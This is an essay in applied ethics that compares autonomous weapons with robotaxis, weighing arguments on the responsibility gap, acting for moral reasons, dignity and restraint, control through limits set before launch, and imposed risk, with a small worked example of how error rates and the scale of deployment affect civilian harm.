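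Since then, good evidence has appeared only for cars. Waymo's robotaxis have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but no army has published a comparable record for autonomous weapons. Such a record would also be harder to compile, because traffic is fairly similar from one month to the next, whereas each war is different and the enemy tries to defeat the weapon. Tank crews, for example, want drones to misidentify their tanks, while pedestrians want cars to recognise them. Dombrovszki dismisses this difference in a footnote, saying that everyone in a war wants a clear distinction between combatants and civilians, but that is presumably not true of the guerrillas he mentions elsewhere, who fight without uniforms.

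Proportionality, which weighs the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, also has no close counterpart in driving. Dombrovszki calls this weighing a computational task that machines should do better than people. A computer may well estimate more accurately how many people a bomb would kill, but someone still has to decide how many deaths the destruction of a bridge would justify. Miller argues that this depends partly on what is morally at stake in the battle, and that war is therefore quite unlike giving a robot-driven car a destination and a fixed road map. Engineers do trade speed against safety when they decide how fast a car may pass a school, but they don't decide how many people it may knowingly kill to arrive on time.

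Dombrovszki is right that many objections apply to both technologies, but an objection can still be much more serious for one of them, especially if the other has benefits that outweigh it. The two remaining objections, about responsibility and about reasons for killing, therefore need a closer look.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the drone mistakes a row of tractors for tanks and kills the farmers driving them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could fairly be held responsible for this kind of mistake. As Dombrovszki presents the argument, the programmers are not responsible because the software learns, so they cannot predict what it will do. They also work in large teams and may not know that someone has reused their code in a weapon. The commander knows even less than the programmers do about how the weapon will react. The weapon cannot understand what it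 has done, and punishing it would be pointless. Since just war theory requires that someone be accountable for killing in war, Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

Dombrovszki replies that a fatal accident with a driverless car raises the same problem. Philosophers who write about cars discuss whether the manufacturer or the owner should answer for the death, and hope to find a solution, while those who write about weapons tend to treat the responsibility gap as a reason for a ban. This is inconsistent if the gap is the same in both cases.

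In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller treat autonomous weapons like other engineered risks, such as bridges. Engineers build a bridge to withstand a certain load, but a small chance of collapse always remains. If it collapses because a builder used bad steel or a driver ignored the weight limit, that person is to blame. If everyone did their job properly, perhaps nobody is, but people do not conclude that it is wrong to build bridges. In the same way, a public authority could decide how reliable a weapon must be and hold its makers and users to that standard. Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, not whether someone is to blame for every death.

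Leveringhaus thinks Sparrow's argument too easily excuses the people who launch the weapon. They may not be able to predict a particular mistake, but they know the weapon can behave unexpectedly and choose to expose others to that risk. States can also pay for harm that nobody in command intended. The United States compensated the families of Afghan civilians whom Staff Sergeant Robert Bales murdered in 2012, although he had left his base without permission. Miller adds that responsibility can be collective, shared by the politicians, commanders, designers, manufacturers and operators who knew of the danger or should have known.

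These replies close most of the gap. A commander who sends the drone over farmland at harvest time, knowing that it confuses tractors with tanks, is reckless in the ordinary sense. The gap remains only if everyone took proper care and the drone still made a mistake that nobody could have expected. Artillery crews can also kill civilians without being at fault, and most people do not think this makes all artillery impermissible.

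But the parallel with cars is weaker when it comes to what victims can do after an accident. People injured by a robotaxi can turn to courts, regulators and insurers. The farmers' families may live in the country that the drone's owners are fighting. They probably can't bring a claim in any court or vote for the authority that decided how reliable the drone had to be. Any compensation will depend largely on the goodwill of the state that launched the drone. States could improve this by promising to compensate civilians regardless of fault, so the difference comes from institutions rather than the machines. Until they do, this difference is a good reason to worry more about the gap for weapons than for cars.

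### Killing for the right reasons

In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser also noticed that many objections to autonomous weapons would rule out driverless cars, so they looked for one that applied only to weapons. Their argument, which Dombrovszki sets out in detail, starts from the traditional requirement in just war theory that a state must have a just cause for going to war and must fight for that reason rather than use it as a pretext. They extend this requirement to soldiers' decisions to kill, and argue that autonomous weapons cannot meet it because they cannot act for moral reasons.

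To show why this matters, they imagine a sociopathic soldier and argue that anyone who finds it wrong to send him into battle should also find it wrong to send an autonomous weapon. The soldier does not enjoy hurting people, but he never sees harm to them as a reason not to do something. He likes following orders, and he joins the army when a neighbouring state invades his country. He kills many enemy soldiers and obeys all the rules that protect civilians, though not because he cares about them.

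Driverless cars may also have to make decisions that kill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people build cars for a peaceful purpose, and that cars will rarely make lethal decisions, whereas weapons will make them constantly. Dombrovszki answers that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, which makes the difference in frequency much smaller. This misses the point of the sociopath example, because the sociopath kills only legitimate targets and the objection is to the way he does it.

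Dombrovszki's appeal to the chain of command is more convincing. Commanders decide what soldiers are to do and bear much of the responsibility for it, so it may be enough for the commander to act for the right reasons. He adds that armies want weapons that carry out instructions without moral feelings of their own, which makes the resemblance to a sociopath intentional. But an ordinary missile also lacks moral feelings, and hardly anyone compares it to a sociopath. A sociopathic soldier is disturbing partly because he is a person, and we expect people to care about those they kill.

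It is also unclear whether the sociopath wrongs his victims more than another soldier would. Leveringhaus distinguishes theories on which the wrongness of a killing depends on the killer's intentions from theories on which it depends on whether the target was liable to attack. On the second kind of theory, an enemy soldier shot by the sociopath suffers no greater wrong than one shot by a man who regrets it afterwards. The example therefore gives us more reason to worry about the sociopath's character than to think that each of his killings is wrong.

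Purves, Jenkins and Strawser write that perhaps no autonomous system should make decisions about life and death, driverless cars included, so they do not insist on treating cars and weapons differently. Dombrovszki's charge of a double standard does not apply to someone who accepts this view, but if driverless cars prevent many deaths, forgoing them would let those deaths happen.

### Dignity and the choice not to fire

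Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who had reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that even an autonomous weapon that always struck lawful targets would be objectionable. He argues that respecting people's dignity means treating each of them as an individual, whereas an autonomous weapon treats a person as an object that matches a description. Its victim also cannot hope to appeal to the humanity of the other side.

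Heyns says that killing an enemy soldier normally requires both that the law permit it and that a human consider it necessary in that particular case. Full autonomy removes the second requirement. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a badly damaged American bomber. He could lawfully have shot it down and would have qualified for a medal, but he escorted it to safety.

Heyns anticipates the comparison with self-driving cars. A car may have to choose between hitting several people and hitting one, but its makers designed it to avoid hitting anyone, whereas a weapon's makers designed it to inflict harm. This difference is much clearer than the difference in frequency. It explains why someone might accept software controlling a car's brakes but not software selecting a person to kill.

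Leveringhaus doubts that autonomous weapons threaten dignity in a new way. An artilleryman who fires at an enemy position does not know which soldiers he will kill. NATO pilots in the Kosovo war bombed from about 15,000 feet without seeing the people below. If an autonomous weapon violates its victims' dignity because nobody considered them individually, so do artillery and high-altitude bombing. This is a strong reply to the claim that everyone deserves individual consideration before being killed, but a weaker one to Heyns's point about restraint, since an artilleryman can stop firing when he sees a white flag.

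In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons might obey the laws of war better than people do. But those laws permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets without requiring it, which leaves room for restraint. An autonomous weapon could instead use all the force the law allows against every target it finds.

Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses in *Just and Unjust Wars*. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell was a poor shot, but he held his fire partly because the man no longer looked like a "Fascist" to him, only like a fellow human being. The law would have allowed Orwell to shoot.

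Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, even if a soldier makes it on a whim, so they avoid the usual reply that soldiers feel anger as well as compassion. But this also makes their argument harder to defend. If a machine killed fewer people than soldiers did, its victims' families would have little reason to prefer soldiers just because the soldiers could have chosen differently. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in suffering might outweigh the loss of choice. They accept that their argument would be weaker against a weapon that could hold its fire as humans sometimes do, although they see few signs that states plan to build one.

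Commanders can already build in some restraint. They could program the drone to ignore tanks driving away from the front, even though the law might allow it to attack them. This would spare some crews, but only in situations that someone had anticipated. Nobody at headquarters would have anticipated a case like Orwell's, in which he chose not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran.

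In a car, compassion and good engineering usually lead to the same action, braking, so passengers lose little if a car that brakes well cannot feel pity. On the battlefield, pity can be a reason not to complete the mission, and a machine that reliably completes its mission cannot act on that reason. Leveringhaus, who has made a similar argument about human agency, considers this a real loss but not a decisive objection to the weapons. He thinks their defenders have to show large humanitarian benefits to justify the loss.

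### Limits set before launch

In a paper published online in November 2025, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) argues that people can control a weapon through the limits they set before launch, even if nobody can intervene afterwards. He borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people decide the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. In his view, human control of the policy is what matters.

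Wood's simplest example is an office thermostat. He sets it to 72°F, and it turns the heating and cooling on and off regardless of why he wants that temperature. Because it does what he wants, he controls the temperature without operating the equipment himself. He uses a second example against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons. In this example, a more advanced thermostat learns how warm he feels and adjusts the room accordingly. One day he is wearing a thick sweater, so it cools the room, although a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and could become ill in the cold. Wood says that he still controls the thermostat and has simply forgotten his duty to his colleague.

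Users can limit a weapon by giving it a small warhead, a short range or a timer that switches it off, or by requiring several sensors to agree before it attacks. In Wood's main example, an anti-tank weapon uses radar, engine noise and ground vibrations to distinguish tanks from cars, but it cannot distinguish tanks from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible commander would keep it away from building sites, or use it over farmland only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be working. Wood says that if a commander wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in an area and chooses a weapon that will do this, the weapon extends her will.

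Wood contrasts this with offloading the will. An analyst who simply defers to software that recommends targets has stopped making moral choices, even if she formally approves every attack. The Israeli officers who described using Lavender may have been in this position. Wood thinks a well-designed system could instead help analysts judge better. But like Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, he denies that a human in the loop guarantees control.

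Wood acknowledges that his defence assumes armies act in good faith and their weapons do not keep learning after launch. He also separates control from permissibility. In his view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it criminally. So even if he is right that the drone extends its commander's will, this does not show that launching it is acceptable.

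The strongest objection is that the drone extends only the will its commander had at launch. Suppose she sends it out at dusk to destroy tanks, and at midnight the two sides agree a ceasefire. She no longer wants the attack, but the drone carries it out anyway. Years before Wood, Heyns criticised autonomous weapons because their users decide to kill in advance and in the abstract, like a legislature that imposes a mandatory death sentence without hearing individual cases.

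An artillery shell cannot be recalled either, as Wood could point out, but it usually lands within a minute or two, so its user's reasons have little time to change. Wood also imagines a thermostat that he can set only in the morning, and says he would still control it. But a cold room can usually be warmed again the next day, whereas a mistaken attack cannot be undone. Wood says that precautions should increase with the time between launch and attack. His defence is therefore convincing for a ten-minute flight over a desert tank battle, but much less so for a six-hour flight over farmland.

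The objection also shows an important difference from a robotaxi, which still responds to its passenger if she changes her mind after delegating the driving.

### Consent and imposed risk

The passenger also chose the ride and benefits from it. This helps to justify exposing her to a small risk of a crash, though it does not excuse a careless company. Neither fact helps to justify the risk to a pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with the car and gains nothing from the trip.

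The pedestrian's risk needs a different justification. If robotaxis replace more dangerous human drivers, she is safer than before. She may ride in one on another day, and she can vote for politicians who promise to restrict them. A company that treated her injury as an acceptable way of completing a trip could also lose its permit. These conditions make the arrangement reasonably fair to her, even though they don't amount to consent.

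A farmer who lives near the tanks has less protection. She has no say in the enemy's rules, and the enemy is not trying to benefit her. If the enemy would otherwise shell the area, a more accurate drone might still make her safer, and she has good reason to prefer it. But if the enemy would otherwise leave the area alone, even a very accurate drone increases her risk.

The tank crews' position is different again, because the drone harms them when it works correctly. Some may be conscripts, and even volunteering for an army is not the same as agreeing to be killed by the enemy. Just war theory justifies attacking them mainly by their role in the fighting rather than by their consent. Transport companies have no comparable justification for harming pedestrians.

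A small example shows how far a lower error rate can justify using the drone. Suppose an area contains ten tanks, and either human crews or the drone would find and attack all ten. Human crews misidentify 5% of the civilian vehicles they inspect as tanks, while the drone misidentifies 2%. The drone costs little and puts no crew at risk, so the army may also send several to search a wider area, which turns out to contain more civilian vehicles but no more tanks.

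| Who searches | Civilian vehicles inspected | Civilian vehicles attacked | Share of attacks that hit civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human crews | 100 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| One drone, same area | 100 | 2 | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Several drones, wider area | 500 | 10 | 10 of 20 (50%) |

If the attack will happen anyway and human crews are the only alternative, using one drone spares three civilian vehicles, which is a strong reason to use it. But the drones in the wider search hit twice as many civilian vehicles as the human crews did, even though each drone is less likely than a crew to misjudge any given vehicle. Once the drones inspect more than 250 civilian vehicles, they can be expected to attack more of them than the human crews would. The example also shows why an error rate of 2% does not mean that only 2% of attacks are mistakes.

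More robotaxi rides could also cause more crashes in total, even if each mile became safer. But the extra rides would benefit the people who took them, and many other rides would replace trips with a human driver. The extra drone flights in the example expose more farmers to danger but find no additional tanks.

The error rate also leaves out the ten tank crews, because killing them counts as success. Whether that success is good depends on the war. Dombrovszki assumes a just war, and answers critics of this assumption by saying that states that ignored rules on using autonomous weapons would probably ignore a ban too. That may be a fair point against a ban, but it does not show that accuracy is valuable when an aggressor uses the weapon. An invading army with a more accurate drone may kill fewer farmers but more of the soldiers defending them. Every death in a robotaxi crash counts against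 the robotaxi, so a low death rate supports the use of robotaxis much more than a low error rate supports the use of autonomous weapons.
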